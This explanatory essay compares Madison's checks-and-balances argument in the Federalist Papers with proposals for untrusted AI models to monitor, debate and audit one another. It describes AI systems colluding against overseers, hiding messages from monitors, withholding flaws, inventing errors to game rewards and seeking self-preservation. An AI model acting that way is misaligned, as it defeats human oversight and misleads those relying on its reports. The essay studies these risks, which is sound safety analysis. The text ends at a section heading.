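# Madison's "ambition must be made to counteract ambition" as a precedent for AI systems that monitor each other

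## Madison's argument and the problem of checking one AI with another

"Ambition must be made to counteract ambition" comes from *The Federalist 51*, which appeared in a New York newspaper on 6 February 1788. It is one of eighty-five essays in which Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay, all writing as "Publius", urged New York to ratify the proposed United States Constitution. Hamilton and Madison both claimed to have written number 51, and the internal evidence favours Madison. The essay is about how to keep a government within its limits when nobody can count on the good character of the people who run it. Madison proposed giving each official the power to resist the others and a personal motive to use it.

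Some AI researchers hope that AI models can check one another in the same way. Models that nobody fully trusts would argue against one another, monitor one another and review one another's work, so that one model would expose another's misconduct. How much Madison's argument supports this hope depends on what he claimed, and the famous sentence is only a small part of that.

Both cases start with delegation. The citizens of a large republic cannot govern in person, so they give power to officials. A company that wants AI models to do its work gives them tasks, files and passwords. In both cases, the recipients may abuse their power, and their work is hard to inspect. Madison addressed the second problem in *The Federalist 48*, where he wrote that a legislature can "mask under complicated and indirect measures" its intrusions on the other branches, and that even legislators often find it hard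 to tell whether a measure exceeds their authority.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume had already stated the working assumption in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), where he endorsed the maxim that anyone who designs a constitution should suppose every man a knave. He thought the maxim false as a description of people, who are mostly more honest in private life than in public, but sound as a rule for design. Honour restrains men much less when they act in a body, because their own party will approve of whatever serves it, and a self-interested majority determines what the whole assembly does.

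### Why written limits do not hold

Madison wrote *The Federalist 47* to answer critics who said that the Constitution blended the legislative, executive and judicial powers, when liberty required their separation. He agreed that putting all three in the same hands was dangerous, and called it "the very definition of tyranny". But he denied that the departments had to be kept entirely apart. Montesquieu, the French jurist usually cited on the subject, had taken Britain as his model, and in Britain the king could veto laws and the House of Lords tried impeachments. On Madison's reading, Montesquieu objected only when the same hands held the *whole* power of two departments. Madison also found no American state constitution that kept the departments entirely apart. Maryland's declared that they ought to be "forever separate and distinct", but it had the legislature appoint the executive.

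The rest of the argument depends on this point because every check mixes powers slightly. A president who can veto a bill, for example, has a hand in making law. Gouverneur Morris, a delegate to the Convention that drafted the Constitution, defended such mixtures on 21 July 1787 with a comparison recorded in Teaching American History's *Debates in the Federal Convention of 1787*. He said that if three neighbours had three farms, nobody would claim that each man's right to defend his own farm blended the farms together.

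In number 48 Madison made the stronger claim that separation cannot last without such mixtures. Most state constitutions relied on precise written boundaries between departments, which he called "parchment barriers", and he said experience had shown that these do little. He considered the legislature the chief offender, "drawing all power into its impetuous vortex", and gave three reasons. Legislators have the people's confidence and know it. Their powers are broad and hard to define, so their overreach is harder to see than a president's or a judge's. They also control public money, including the pay of everyone else in government.

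His evidence came from two states. For Virginia, he quoted Thomas Jefferson, its former governor, who complained that all the powers of government had ended up with the legislature, which the state's constitution expressly forbade, and that "173 despots would surely be as oppressive as one". For Pennsylvania, he used the findings of the Council of Censors, which met in 1783 and 1784 to examine whether anyone had violated the state constitution. The Council found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing the bills for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution fixed.

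Two states, over a period that included a war, are a small sample, and Madison was campaigning for ratification. He conceded that the war caused some of Pennsylvania's breaches and that the state's executive had committed breaches too. Still, the cases establish that an explicit written rule can be routinely violated when nobody with an interest in the rule is in a position to enforce it.

### Why the people cannot be the regular umpire

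Jefferson proposed appealing to the people, who set those limits, when written limits on power fail. Whenever two of the three branches agreed, each by a two-thirds vote, they could call a convention to correct breaches of the constitution. In *The Federalist 49*, Madison accepted the principle, since the people are "the only legitimate fountain of power", and he wanted such appeals to remain possible for great occasions. But he rejected them as a routine method of enforcement, for several reasons.

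One objection was that the procedure fails when two branches combine against the third. To block the convention, the legislature need only win over one of the other branches, or even a third of that branch's members. Another was that each appeal would advertise some defect in the government, and frequent appeals would wear away the respect that institutions gain over time. A third was that appeals could stir up public passions over constitutional questions. But the greatest objection, Madison said, was that the wrong side, the legislature, would usually win. Legislators are numerous, live among the people and have friends and relations everywhere, while judges are few and remote. The same influence that got a man into the legislature would get him into the convention, where he would judge his own conduct.

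*The Federalist 50* rejects having the people review the government on a fixed schedule. If the reviews were close together, they would take place amid the same passions as the events under review, and if they were far apart, the threat would be too distant to restrain anyone. Madison doubted that an assembly "eagerly bent on some favorite object" would be stopped by the prospect of censure ten, fifteen or twenty years later. He argued that the harm would often be complete before the review, and would otherwise have taken root.

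The same Council of Censors gave Madison a test case. Several of its leading members had held office during the years under review, so they were judging their own conduct. The Council also split into two fixed parties. As evidence, Madison pointed out that the same members opposed each other on question after question, however unconnected. He observed that people who think coolly about many separate questions will disagree with their usual allies on some of them, and that when they never do, some common passion is deciding for them. The Council could identify violations of the constitution but had no power to correct them. As far as Madison knew, its rulings changed nothing in practice, and in one instance the legislature appears to have rejected its reading of the constitution and won.

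### Means and motives

That left the internal arrangement of the government. Number 51 begins from the failure of all "exterior provisions" and proposes to arrange the departments so that each keeps the others in their places. The conditions that Madison states are these:

- Each department should have a will of its own. To secure this, its members should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of the others.
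- The pay of its members should depend as little as possible on the other departments. If Congress could starve the judges, he wrote in effect, their independence in every other respect would be "merely nominal".
- Each department should have means of defence that match the danger it faces.
- The interest of the person should be tied to the rights of the office, so that an official who defends the powers of his place is also looking after himself.

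Taken strictly, Madison's rule on appointments would require the people to choose every judge, president and legislator through entirely separate channels. He made an exception for judges because their work needs special qualifications, and because a judge with permanent tenure soon loses any sense of owing something to whoever appointed him. He allowed no such exception on pay. Hamilton agreed, warning in *Federalist No. 73* that a legislature with discretion over the president's salary could make him "obsequious" to it.

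The conditions serve two ends, supplying what Madison calls "the necessary constitutional means, and personal motives, to resist encroachments of the others". Means are the powers a checker needs to resist: access to information, a channel to report through, and authority to block or undo actions. Motive is whatever makes the checker want to use those powers. A checker needs both. Jefferson had described the lack of both in Virginia, in a passage Madison quoted three essays earlier. Because judges and executive officers depended on the legislature for their living, Jefferson wrote, "no opposition is likely to be made" (a failure of motive), "nor if made can it be effectual" (a failure of means). Morris made the same two criticisms of the proposed presidency in the debate of 21 July, arguing that the president would have only a slight and temporary interest in his powers and feeble means of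 defending them.

A checker can also have ample power but the wrong motive. Benjamin Franklin described such a case to the Convention, in a speech printed in the University of Chicago Press' *Records of the Federal Convention*. The colonial governors of Pennsylvania had an absolute veto, which they used to extract money for themselves rather than to protect anyone else. No good law passed without a private bargain with the governor, and eventually it became regular practice to present him with an order for payment from the treasury along with the bills for signature.

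Hume thought the House of Commons was strong enough to take over the rest of the British constitution, but held back because the Crown had so many offices to give away that most members gained more by leaving the balance alone. This case fits Madison's argument only in part. Private interest restrains a powerful body, as he wanted, but it does so by separating members' interests from the constitutional rights of their office. The same patronage that restrains an overly powerful house would make a weak checker useless. So knowing that checkers are self-interested isn't enough to judge a system of checks. We also need to know what each one gains by resisting and what it gains by going along.

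### Unequal branches, and why the checks are auxiliary

Madison argued in Federalist No. 51 that the three branches of a republic could not have equal defences, because the legislature "necessarily, predominates". He therefore proposed to strengthen the weaker side and to weaken the legislature by dividing it into two houses. The houses would be as unlike as possible, with different modes of election and "different principles of action". If both answered to the same voters in the same way, the second would tend to approve whatever the first had done.

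Madison thought the executive needed strengthening, and had explained why in a speech to the Convention on 6 June 1787. A republican president lacks a king's wealth, rank and permanent stake in the country. Rivals will attack him and foreign powers may try to bribe him, so he would need "being controuled as well as supported". Madison distrusted an absolute veto, though it seemed the natural defence, because a president might not dare to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. He preferred some link between the president and the weaker house of the legislature that would lead that house to support the president's rights without abandoning its own. He did not say exactly what the link would be. The Convention's rule that two thirds of each house can override a veto has part of the effect he wanted, because a president can sustain a veto with the support of just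 over a third of either house, but not without allies.

Delegates to the Constitutional Convention disagreed about how far to strengthen one checker by joining it to another. James Wilson moved to give the judges a share in the veto, and Madison seconded the motion. Elbridge Gerry objected that this would bind the executive and judges in an "offensive and defensive alliance" against the legislature. Wilson answered that it would take the weight of both to balance the legislature. The motion lost, three states to four, with two divided. Both men had reasonable concerns, since a single checker may be too weak, but checkers that join forces may stop checking each other.

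Madison called that motion an "auxiliary precaution" when he defended it, and he used the term again in number 51, where he writes that dependence on the people is "the primary controul on the government" and that experience has taught the need for auxiliary precautions. This is compatible with the two essays in which he opposes letting the people settle disputes between branches. Voters choose and dismiss the officials, but they are badly placed to rule on each boundary dispute, so the officials must check one another between elections. These internal checks cannot replace the voters. In a speech of 20 June 1788, Madison told the Virginians debating ratification that "no theoretical checks" could make them secure if the people lacked the virtue and intelligence to choose decent representatives, and he called the contrary belief chimerical.

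Madison also distrusted a power independent of society, such as a hereditary king. It might protect a minority from an unjust majority, but it "may as well espouse the unjust views of the major" party, or turn against both. To protect minorities, he relied instead on the division of power between the states and the federal government, and on a country so large and varied that an oppressive majority would seldom form.

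### Untrusted models and the limits of human reading

An AI model here means a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights. A developer adjusts the weights in training until the model's outputs score well. An agent is a running copy of a model that pursues a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a company's email account. Developers can run thousands of copies of one model at once, all with the same weights.

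An untrusted model is one whose developer cannot rule out that it would act against the developer's wishes if it could get away with it. The term describes the developer's evidence, much as Hume's maxim describes a designer's caution, so an untrusted model may be perfectly reliable. A reliable model and a model that behaves well only when someone is likely to notice misbehavior can produce identical results on every test, and no one yet knows how to tell them apart dependably by examining their weights.

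Checking everything by hand is not feasible. Suppose a firm runs a thousand agents and each writes five pages of actions and notes an hour. A person who spends two minutes on a page reads thirty pages an hour, so the firm would need about 167 people reading without a pause. Many of them would also lack the expertise to see what was wrong with competent-looking code, and a model trying to conceal a problem would not make it obvious. Reading a random sample catches frequent faults but will probably miss a single bad action in a hundred thousand, which may be the one that matters. Developers therefore have a reason to give some of the inspection to other models, even if they cannot fully trust those either.

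### Debate, monitoring and adversarial review

In debate, two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, and only one can win. The judge is a human, or a weaker model that the developer has better grounds to trust. Suppose a tenant wants to know whether a forty-page lease lets her leave in March without a penalty. One model argues that it does and the other that it does not, each quoting clauses and attacking the other's reading. The judge reads only the two or three clauses in dispute. The hope is that the opposing model can expose a dishonest argument, and that judging an exposed argument is easier than finding the answer from scratch.

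In monitoring, one model, the monitor, watches another model's actions or records and flags misconduct. If a small shop lets an agent answer its email and issue refunds, a monitor can read the log of every step and flag a refund to an account that matches no customer. The shopkeeper acts as the judge, reviewing flagged cases, and can cancel the payment. The monitor's usefulness depends heavily on its false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flags. If the rate is high, the shopkeeper soon ends up reading everything again or ignoring the flags.

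Adversarial review rewards one model for finding faults in another model's work. For example, one model might fill in a family's tax return, and a second might earn a reward for each error it finds before the family files it. Unlike a debater, the reviewer does not have to defend a rival answer, and it earns the same reward whether an error is accidental or deliberate. Someone still has to confirm that the errors are real, because otherwise the reviewer can raise its score by inventing them. This is a form of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend.

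The designers of all three procedures must supply the means and the motive that Madison asked for. They supply the means by granting access and authority, and the motive by training with a reward in place of an official's ambition. The procedures can also fail in two ways that granting authority cannot fix. One is collusion, in which the checker and the checked cooperate against the party they are meant to serve, as the governors of Pennsylvania and the men who paid them did. The other is correlated error, in which two models tend to make the same mistakes and so fail to catch each other's. Correlated error can occur without bad intent, and copies of one model are especially prone to it because their weights are identical.

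## The comparison as AI writers have argued it

The idea that AI systems could restrain one another predates today's models. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early writing on nanotechnology, pointed out in his 1980s book *Engines of Creation* that institutions already control other institutions, and took this as a hint that "AI systems can control AI systems". The Foresight Institute's *WELCOME NEW PLAYERS*, a chapter of the book *Gaming the Future*, repeats his remark. Drexler recalls in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him around 1990 to publish a fuller version.

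Later writers often borrow the vocabulary of the American constitution, but they apply it to different arrangements. Some propose checks that a developer would build among its own models. Others imagine a society in which many AI systems with many owners restrain each other. Nobody can decide how all the systems in a society are trained and connected, as a developer can for its own models.

### Guardians, auditors and informers

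In *To Keep AI Safe — Use AI* (2016), Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, and the sociologist Amitai Etzioni called for "guardian AI" that would monitor, audit and interrogate other AI programs and, in extreme cases, shut them down. They reasoned from computer security, where people already use software to police other software.

Their main example is a bank that uses an AI program to sort loan applications. The bank has told the designers to ignore race and anything that stands in for it, such as ZIP codes. The program still turns down Black applicants whose credit scores are as good as those of white applicants it approves. Because the program keeps revising its own model as data come in, the bank and the designers may not know why. A guardian could find out whether the fault lay in the original program or in something it learned later.

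This example makes a good case that one program can have the means to check another, since it can read what no person has time to read. It doesn't test motive, because the loan program is not hiding anything and the guardian has no reason to go easy on it. The Etzionis did see the harder problem of who would guard the guardians, and admitted that nobody seemed to have a satisfactory answer. Their proposal, which was close to Madison's, was to divide power among several guardians and give the final say to the people who are subject to the software.

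In *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, lists "AI checks and balances" among three ways that humanity might avoid losing control to AI. A developer might give two models opposing incentives by training one to give answers that people rate highly and rewarding the other, an auditor, for showing that a highly rated answer is misleading.

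He applies the idea to security flaws in software. A model with some unintended aim might find a flaw and not report it until it could use several together. If the developer trains a model with rewards only for finding and patching flaws, that model gets more reward for reporting a flaw than for almost anything else it can do, and it scores very badly if it reports none. If the developer then adds more models of the same kind, each has to find flaws the others missed to score even moderately well. A model that withholds a flaw gains less by doing so, because another may well report it. Of all the proposals here, this comes closest to ambition counteracting ambition, because it explains why a checker that isn't trying to help its developer would still report the flaws it finds.

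Karnofsky gives two ways that having AI systems check each other could go wrong. The auditors might have unintended aims that are best served by leaving out the most important problems they find, or the argument between models might become too hard for a human to referee. He borrows the researcher Ajeya Cotra's analogy of an eight-year-old who has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it. The child can ask the candidates to criticise each other, but Karnofsky thinks it is uncertain, and depends on the details, whether the child could tell who is right if one adult says that another is lying.

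David Brin, a science-fiction novelist who trained as a physicist, argues in WIRED's *Give Every AI a Soul—or Else* that only rivalry has ever restrained powerful people, as when lawyers oppose lawyers and companies oppose companies. He therefore proposes that AI systems throughout society inform on one another in return for memory, processing power or access to physical resources. Since rivalry needs separate individuals, Brin wants every powerful AI to have a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware. People and other AIs would refuse to do business with any system that could not prove its identity.

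Brin also wants the rivals to be "of relatively equal competitive strength", but he would reward informers with memory and processing power, so the best informers would become stronger than the others. Madison faced a similar problem with the legislature, the predominant branch, and divided it into two houses. Brin offers no comparable remedy. He also declines to describe the courts that would decide whether an accusation was fair, and he says he doesn't know whether the scheme would work.

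The Foresight Institute makes the most explicit use of Madison. Its chapter treats large human institutions as a kind of superintelligence whose values may differ from those of the people under them, and says this problem terrified Madison. It describes the Constitution as giving officials only the power their jobs required and setting institutions against each other, at some loss of speed. The aim was to avoid tyranny rather than to serve everyone perfectly, and the chapter recommends the same modest aim for AI. It argues that an AI that is one small player among many has an interest in keeping the common rules, because they let it benefit from everyone else's work.

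The chapter warns that this interest weakens if one system grows until the rest of the world is not much bigger than it is. The chapter also describes abilities that no official has had. In a study by de Witt and colleagues, one AI system concealed insider information about Microsoft in a remark about the weather, and another decoded the remark and based investment advice on it. Work by Andrew Critch and colleagues suggests that agents able to inspect each other's code might cooperate where we would normally expect them not to. If AI systems don't have to rely on trust as much as human conspirators do, the American record is weaker evidence about them than the chapter's optimism suggests.

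Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, use Madison for another purpose. They treat certain AI systems as a fourth holder of power in society, beside people, the state and enterprises, and ask how each of the four can restrain the others. People can refuse to adopt a system, legislatures can ban it, and companies can limit its capabilities. The checks they list for AI to use on the other three include manipulating prices and people's choices and moving faster than regulators can, though it is hard to see whom these would protect.

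The AI architecture they call Madisonian consists mostly of human institutions, such as local vetoes on the use of AI, oversight bodies that can compel evidence, and grants of authority that lapse unless renewed. Their list doesn't include one AI checking another. Their proposal is a reasonable use of Madison, but it supports dividing power around AI and gives almost no reason to hope that untrusted models would police each other.

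### Drexler's case that collusion can be prevented

All these proposals fail if the monitoring systems collude with the systems they monitor. Drexler's technical report *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) gives the most careful argument that this can be avoided. He returned to the argument in 2022, and *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* reprints the relevant section with later comments.

Drexler's argument concerns systems that answer questions, where an answer can be a plan or a criticism of someone else's plan. He supposes that each system may be far more capable than any person and may be willing to deceive. He claims people could still get trustworthy answers from a group of them, because a group can be trustworthy even when no member is.

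He begins with what makes collusion easy. It helps if only a few actors need to take part and if the plot survives a defector. It helps if the actors resemble each other, can talk freely, and deal with each other repeatedly in full view of what each has done. And it helps if they all know that these things are so. A developer can reverse each of these:

- Use many systems, so that a plot has to include more of them.
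- Make a plot fail unless everyone joins it. If five critics examine an answer and any one of them can expose it, a deceiver needs the silence of all five.
- Give the systems different training histories and opposed objectives.
- Let information pass only through a few channels that the developer has chosen.
- Put each question to a fixed model that has no memory of earlier questions. Conspirators who meet again can reward loyalty and punish betrayal, and a model that decides once and remembers nothing cannot.
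- Withhold facts about the wider situation, so that no system knows enough to guess what the others will do.

Drexler adds that there are already good engineering reasons for most of these measures, because competing proposals improve the answers, varied critics catch more errors, and fixed models give stable results. If he is right, developers would give up little by adopting them for safety, and would be more likely to do so.

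Drexler also assumes that developers control what information reaches the systems, in training and in use. For the argument to work, someone must also receive a critic's report of a deception, recognise that it is true and act on it, but Drexler does not list this requirement. In the larger scheme he sketches, people choose between plans while AI advisers compete to point out the problems. Even without collusion, this scheme could fail if those people judged the advice badly.

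In his section heading, Drexler says that collusion "can readily be avoided", but in the text he says only that preventing it seems possible and practical, and he asks for deeper exploration. He supports this with elementary game theory and a judgement about engineering habits, and has no working system as evidence.

The judgement about habits now holds only in part. Developers do use critics and competing proposals. But a developer that runs thousands of copies of one model as agents, each with a memory and a long task, has chosen similar actors and repeated decisions because they are cheap and useful. Nobody has to build that way, but the convenient choice now conflicts with several of Drexler's conditions, so a developer who wants to meet them may have to give something up.

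### The reply that capable AIs would collude

*AGI Ruin* (2022), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky thinks that if twenty superintelligences with different goals lived alongside humanity, they would naturally cooperate with each other instead of keeping each other in check, and would leave humanity out. Humans could not take part in their agreements, he argues, because those agreements would depend on the AIs reasoning about one another's code.

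In his example, an AI that secretly wants paperclips checks designs by another AI that secretly wants staples. The designer could commit to sharing half the universe with any checker that approves its designs. A checker that can verify this commitment has a reason to approve the design. The two AIs share no goals, and neither has to send the other any message beyond the design.

Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares return to the subject in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They describe a city of sociopaths that a few children supposedly govern. At first the sociopaths belong to warring factions, which suits the children. The children also keep a chest of treasure, from which they pay any sociopath who informs on a plot. This arrangement lasts until the sociopaths can take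 the chest.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the stakes make matters worse. If people used misaligned AIs to work out how to build a superintelligence that shares human values, success would permanently end those AIs' chance to control the universe. They compare this to asking the sociopaths to complete a ritual that will make the children rulers forever. The sociopaths would try hardest to join forces just as the ritual neared its end.

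This reply denies some of Drexler's premises and passes over others:

- It denies that opposed objectives will keep the systems apart. Their rivalry over rewards may be small beside what they would all gain by getting rid of the humans.
- It denies that a developer can keep communication within chosen channels. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that AIs can already pass each other secret messages, even when their training was separate.
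- It denies that humans will keep control of the reward, which is the point of the chest.
- It denies that a group can be more trustworthy than its members. If people can't get good work out of a single AI, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, bringing in others will probably not fix that.

If that last claim held for agents in general, it would refute Madison as well as Drexler, because the Constitution was supposed to work even on the prudent assumption that officials are knaves. The claim is much more plausible when the members of the group could overpower everyone else, as the sociopaths could, unlike a few dishonest judges. So whether it applies to AIs depends mostly on how powerful they are and what humans still control when the AIs would like to rebel.

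The evidence about secret messages deserves some weight, but less than they give it. It shows that a developer who reads all the traffic between two models may not know everything that has passed between them, but not that the models would agree to cover for each other. That would also require a shared purpose and some confidence that the other model would keep its side of the agreement.

The reply does not mention that the city has none of Drexler's precautions. The sociopaths live together, talk, remember who betrayed whom and know that children are in charge. The image includes almost every condition that Drexler said makes collusion easy.

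The paperclip example is a better objection to Drexler's conditions. A deal based on reasoning about code needs no conversation or history of past dealings, so limits on memory and channels may not stop it. But it does need a checker that can verify what another very complicated system will do and knows enough to recognise the offer. Yudkowsky says this is beyond intelligences of human level, so his objection in this form does not refute Drexler's conditions for systems of roughly human ability, though these may still collude in more ordinary ways. For systems far beyond that level, neither side has a proof. Surely some possible groups of superintelligences would include an informer and others would not, and the dispute is over which kind developers would build.

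Yudkowsky and Soares also ask whether any monitor could be clever enough to see through the monitored AI's tricks, yet simple enough that nobody need worry about its own loyalty. Karnofsky hopes a mixed group would help, because a powerful model would then have to deceive weaker models with different weaknesses. Comparing AIs to sociopaths or senators can't settle whether a model of suitable ability exists for a given task, but researchers can test this on the models they have.

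### Madison's conditions, one by one

The table lists what each of Madison's conditions would require of an AI system, since none of these writers goes through them one by one. "Inferred" marks a pairing that follows from Madison's text but that none of the writers makes. In the other rows, the named writers propose the AI counterpart, usually without mentioning Madison's condition.

| Madison's condition | Counterpart for AI models | Who proposes it | Where it may fail |
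|---|---|---|---|
| Each department has a will of its own | The developer trains the checker independently of the model it checks | Inferred; Drexler asks for different histories and objectives | Copies share weights, and separately trained models may still be alike |
| Members have little say in appointing the other departments | The checked model takes no part in training or choosing its checker | Inferred | One developer usually appoints both |
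| Pay does not depend on the other departments | The checker's reward does not depend on the checked model's approval | Inferred; Karnofsky gives auditors a separate reward | Someone must score the checker's reports correctly |
| Means of defence match the danger | Access to records, a channel for reports, authority to block or undo | Etzioni and Etzioni | The checker may misuse its authority |
| The official's interest is tied to the rights of the office | A reward for exposing faults | Karnofsky; Brin | The trained motive may not be the intended one |
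| The people are the primary control | A human judge | Etzioni and Etzioni; Drexler | The judge may understand less than the models do |

Madison's requirement that each department have "a will of its own" is hard to meet with copies of the same model. He could assume that a senator and a president were two people with separate careers. Two copies of a model share each other's mistakes, and they could cooperate without communicating, since each can predict the other by considering what it would do in the other's place.

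Giving two copies of a model different instructions creates two roles, but it is much less clear that it creates two wills. Training the copies further with different rewards changes their weights, so they are no longer strict copies, though they start from the same place. At the other extreme, *preventing the apocalypse with power distribution theory*, a forum post that its author labels speculative, proposes several powerful guardians that are developed and trained entirely separately. Even that may not be enough, because models from different developers can also resemble one another.

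Karnofsky sees an advantage in using similar models to check each other. A model that learns to fool human auditors may have more trouble fooling a near copy of itself. Both this and the worry about shared mistakes could be true, since a similar checker may be better at understanding what the other model is doing but less likely to object to it.

Appointment looks easier, since a developer can keep the checked model away from the training of its checker, but the developer then appoints every model. Madison wanted to avoid having one branch choose the others, and he would have recognised this as a government in which a single patron fills every office. That may be acceptable if the checks exist to protect the developer from its models, but they would not protect the public from the developer. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want human institutions to provide that protection.

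A checker's means of checking depend mostly on what the developer grants, but a checker that learns everything from the model it checks has very little independence, whatever its formal powers. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a design for company information systems, separates the agents that propose actions from a layer that holds the rules. It claims that this separation makes collusion difficult only if the information reaching the rule layer is sound. So either a component other than the agent under evaluation has to verify the decisive facts, or the rule layer has to collect them itself.

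There is also a case for limiting monitors' power. The Foresight Institute praises the Constitution for giving officials the least power necessary, and a monitor with authority to halt any system in a company would be a tempting target for capture. Letting monitors read widely but act only in narrow ways is a sensible compromise, but it helps only if whoever holds the remaining authority responds to their reports.

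The comparison is weakest on motive. Madison found ambition already present in the people who sought office, and his problem was to attach it to the right offices. A developer has to produce the motive through training and has no dependable way to confirm the result. Rewarding a model for reporting faults makes reporting more likely in situations like those in training, but the model may not want faults exposed when the stakes are new or when it could gain something else by staying silent. However, a developer can try several rewards, test each resulting model many times and discard the failures, which no constitutional convention could do with presidents.

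A reward for finding fault is also narrower than ambition. An ambitious official defends the whole of his office, even against intrusions that nobody foresaw. A model rewarded only for finding errors in code might ignore a forged expense claim, but it may also have no motive to enlarge its own powers. Writers disagree about whether its aims would stay that narrow. Drexler holds that optimizing a system strongly for a task can strongly constrain what it does. Karnofsky thinks that training by trial and error may give a model ambitious aims that its developer never intended. The Foresight Institute cites Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any goal gives an advanced AI a reason to preserve itself and acquire resources.

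The human judge has a different role from the people in Madison's argument. A person who judges debates between models, or decides what to do about a monitor's report, settles disputes one by one. Madison did not want the people to do this routinely, because he expected the more influential side to win. His objection also applies to the human judge if one model is more persuasive than the other, or if both are too persuasive for the judge to assess well.

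The judge does have some advantages over Madison's voters. The judge need not be neutral between the parties or depend on them for news, and a developer can give the judge time, tools and the power to refuse both answers. Experiments are needed to show how far these advantages make up for a difference in ability.

### Designs that copy the three branches

Some designers have copied the structure of the American government more literally, by dividing an AI system's work among a legislature, an executive and a judiciary. *Anchoring Distributed Agency* (2018) gave the rationale that an actor that both issues directives and interprets the rules can bend its interpretation to suit what it has already decided to do. The paper also observed that the usual three branches leave monitoring to individual participants, and cited a proposal by De Mulder and Meijer (2012) to extend the separation of powers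 to monitoring bodies. Chang, in *A Checks-and-Balances Framework for Context-Aware Ethical AI Alignment*, separates a knowledge branch from legislative and judicial ones to govern a model's ethical behaviour. Madison also started with the separation of functions, in Federalist No. 47, but he spent the next four essays explaining why it was not enough.

The most elaborate versions of the comparison are for groups of agents. In *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, Ruan (2026) objects that current systems let the same agent plan a task, carry it out and evaluate the result, which he calls the "Logic Monopoly". In his remedy, one branch sets the rules, another does the work and a third verifies the results before anything irreversible happens. Agents also put down a deposit, called a stake, and lose some of it if they break the rules. Ruan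 illustrates the scheme with a financial settlement that crosses several borders, but the example does not test the design. He is not a neutral assessor, since he works at the NetX Foundation and the scheme relies on a digital currency called $NETX.

In *AgentCity*, Ruan and Zhang (2026) turn the idea into a system for agents that belong to different owners. The agents legislate by writing smart contracts, which are programs on a public ledger that run automatically when their conditions are met. Ordinary software carries out the work within those contracts. Humans adjudicate, and a record links every agent to a responsible person who receives the rewards and penalties.

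The ledger is attractive partly because it is open to everyone. Ruan and Zhang measure how much of a system a person can inspect by the share of connections between its services that the person can see. Someone who can see 40 out of 200 connections has a share of 0.2, which leaves a gap of 0.8. Recording every connection on the ledger raises the share to 1. They acknowledge that what happens inside each service remains hidden. The record would therefore show that one agent hired another, but not whether the work was honest.

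Boundaries in software are stronger than the "parchment barriers" that Madison dismissed. A contract on the ledger can block an operation by an agent that lacks permission, so enforcement doesn't depend on a clerk being brave enough to object. Ruan and Zhang say that this makes unconstitutional legislation impossible rather than just punishable. That can be true only of violations that the system's tests detect. Software can check who signed a contract far more easily than whether a report is misleading, so catching misleading reports still depends on someone who cares enough to look.

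The design sets boundaries and also partly supplies a motive. The agents that do the work, called producers, have stakes and reputations to lose, so they have a reason to avoid penalties for their own conduct. They also compete for tasks, so a producer may gain when a rival is caught. That motive is something like ambition, but producers could also gain from false accusations if nobody tested them. Ruan warns in the working paper that reputation alone is a signal that agents will learn to game, and cites a simulated economy in which 31.4% of the agents became deceptive during crises and gathered wealth 234% faster than honest ones.

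The agents that do the checking in AgentCity have the weakest motive to do it. They belong to a separate class called clerks. One clerk, the Regulator, inspects the legislative process and briefs the others on the evidence. Clerks cannot vote or hold stakes, so they cannot profit from their decisions, but a Regulator also loses no deposit if it overlooks a violation. Fixed limits on their authority, a public record and the human adjudicators are supposed to keep the clerks honest. Ruan and Zhang leave making the clerks electable and analysing the effects of hostile clerks to future work.

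The human owners have a clearer interest, because the penalties reach them. Ruan and Zhang's central claim is that a society of agents will behave acceptably if each owner keeps his own agent in line and most owners are reasonable. But an owner's interest is mainly in his own agent. Two owners whose agents profit together at a third party's expense would both have reason to say nothing, much as the Pennsylvania assembly and governors did once they had agreed on a price.

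## How human officials and auditors have behaved as checks

The Constitution is a useful precedent for AI only if the officials it set against one another actually resisted one another. Before it took effect, critics doubted that they would, and lawyers and political scientists still argue about how well Congress checks presidents. A field experiment on pollution auditors in India provides a kind of evidence that no legislature can for Madison's condition that a checker's pay should not depend on whoever it checks.

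### Doubts in 1787 and 1788

Samuel Bryan attacked the theory of balanced powers in *Centinel 1* in October 1787, four months before *The Federalist 51* appeared. Bryan was an Antifederalist who had been a clerk to Pennsylvania's Council of Censors, whose failure Madison later used as evidence. He was criticizing John Adams's argument that three powers with opposed interests would hold one another in equilibrium. Law & Liberty's *Centinel's Criticism of Checks and Balances* points out that Adams's views were not identical to Madison's, but most of Bryan's objections apply to both men.

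Bryan argued that the designers would have to give the three orders equal weight and interests so distinct that no two would ever combine against the third. He knew of no government that had managed it. Even if one did, he thought the balance would not last a day. People differ in talent and industry, so one body would become stronger than the others and use its added power to gain more. Madison could answer part of this, since he never assumed equal branches. But he could hardly dismiss the danger of combination, because he raised it himself as an objection to Jefferson's plan for conventions.

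Bryan also feared that a complicated government would obscure who was responsible for abuses. If the Senate, the House and the President all contributed to an abuse, voters would disagree about whom to blame and might punish nobody. He preferred a single legislature with short terms, so that the people would know who had caused a grievance. Adding more checkers to a system carries the same risk of obscuring responsibility.

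In a speech of 9 June 1788 (*Virginia Ratifying Convention*), Patrick Henry shared Madison's low opinion of human nature but thought the Constitution had failed to allow for it. He wanted "checks founded on self-love", and said that Britain had them. A member of the House of Lords had every reason to step in if the king tried to crush the Commons or the Commons tried to destroy the king, because he could expect his own order to fall next. Henry said that the American President and senators, by contrast, "have nothing to lose".

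Madison had conceded as much about the president at the Convention. But hereditary interest was a weaker safeguard than Henry supposed. Bryan already thought the British balance existed only in name. In 1911 the Lords voted to give up most of their veto after the government threatened to create enough new peers to outvote them.

### Loyalty to party and loyalty to branch

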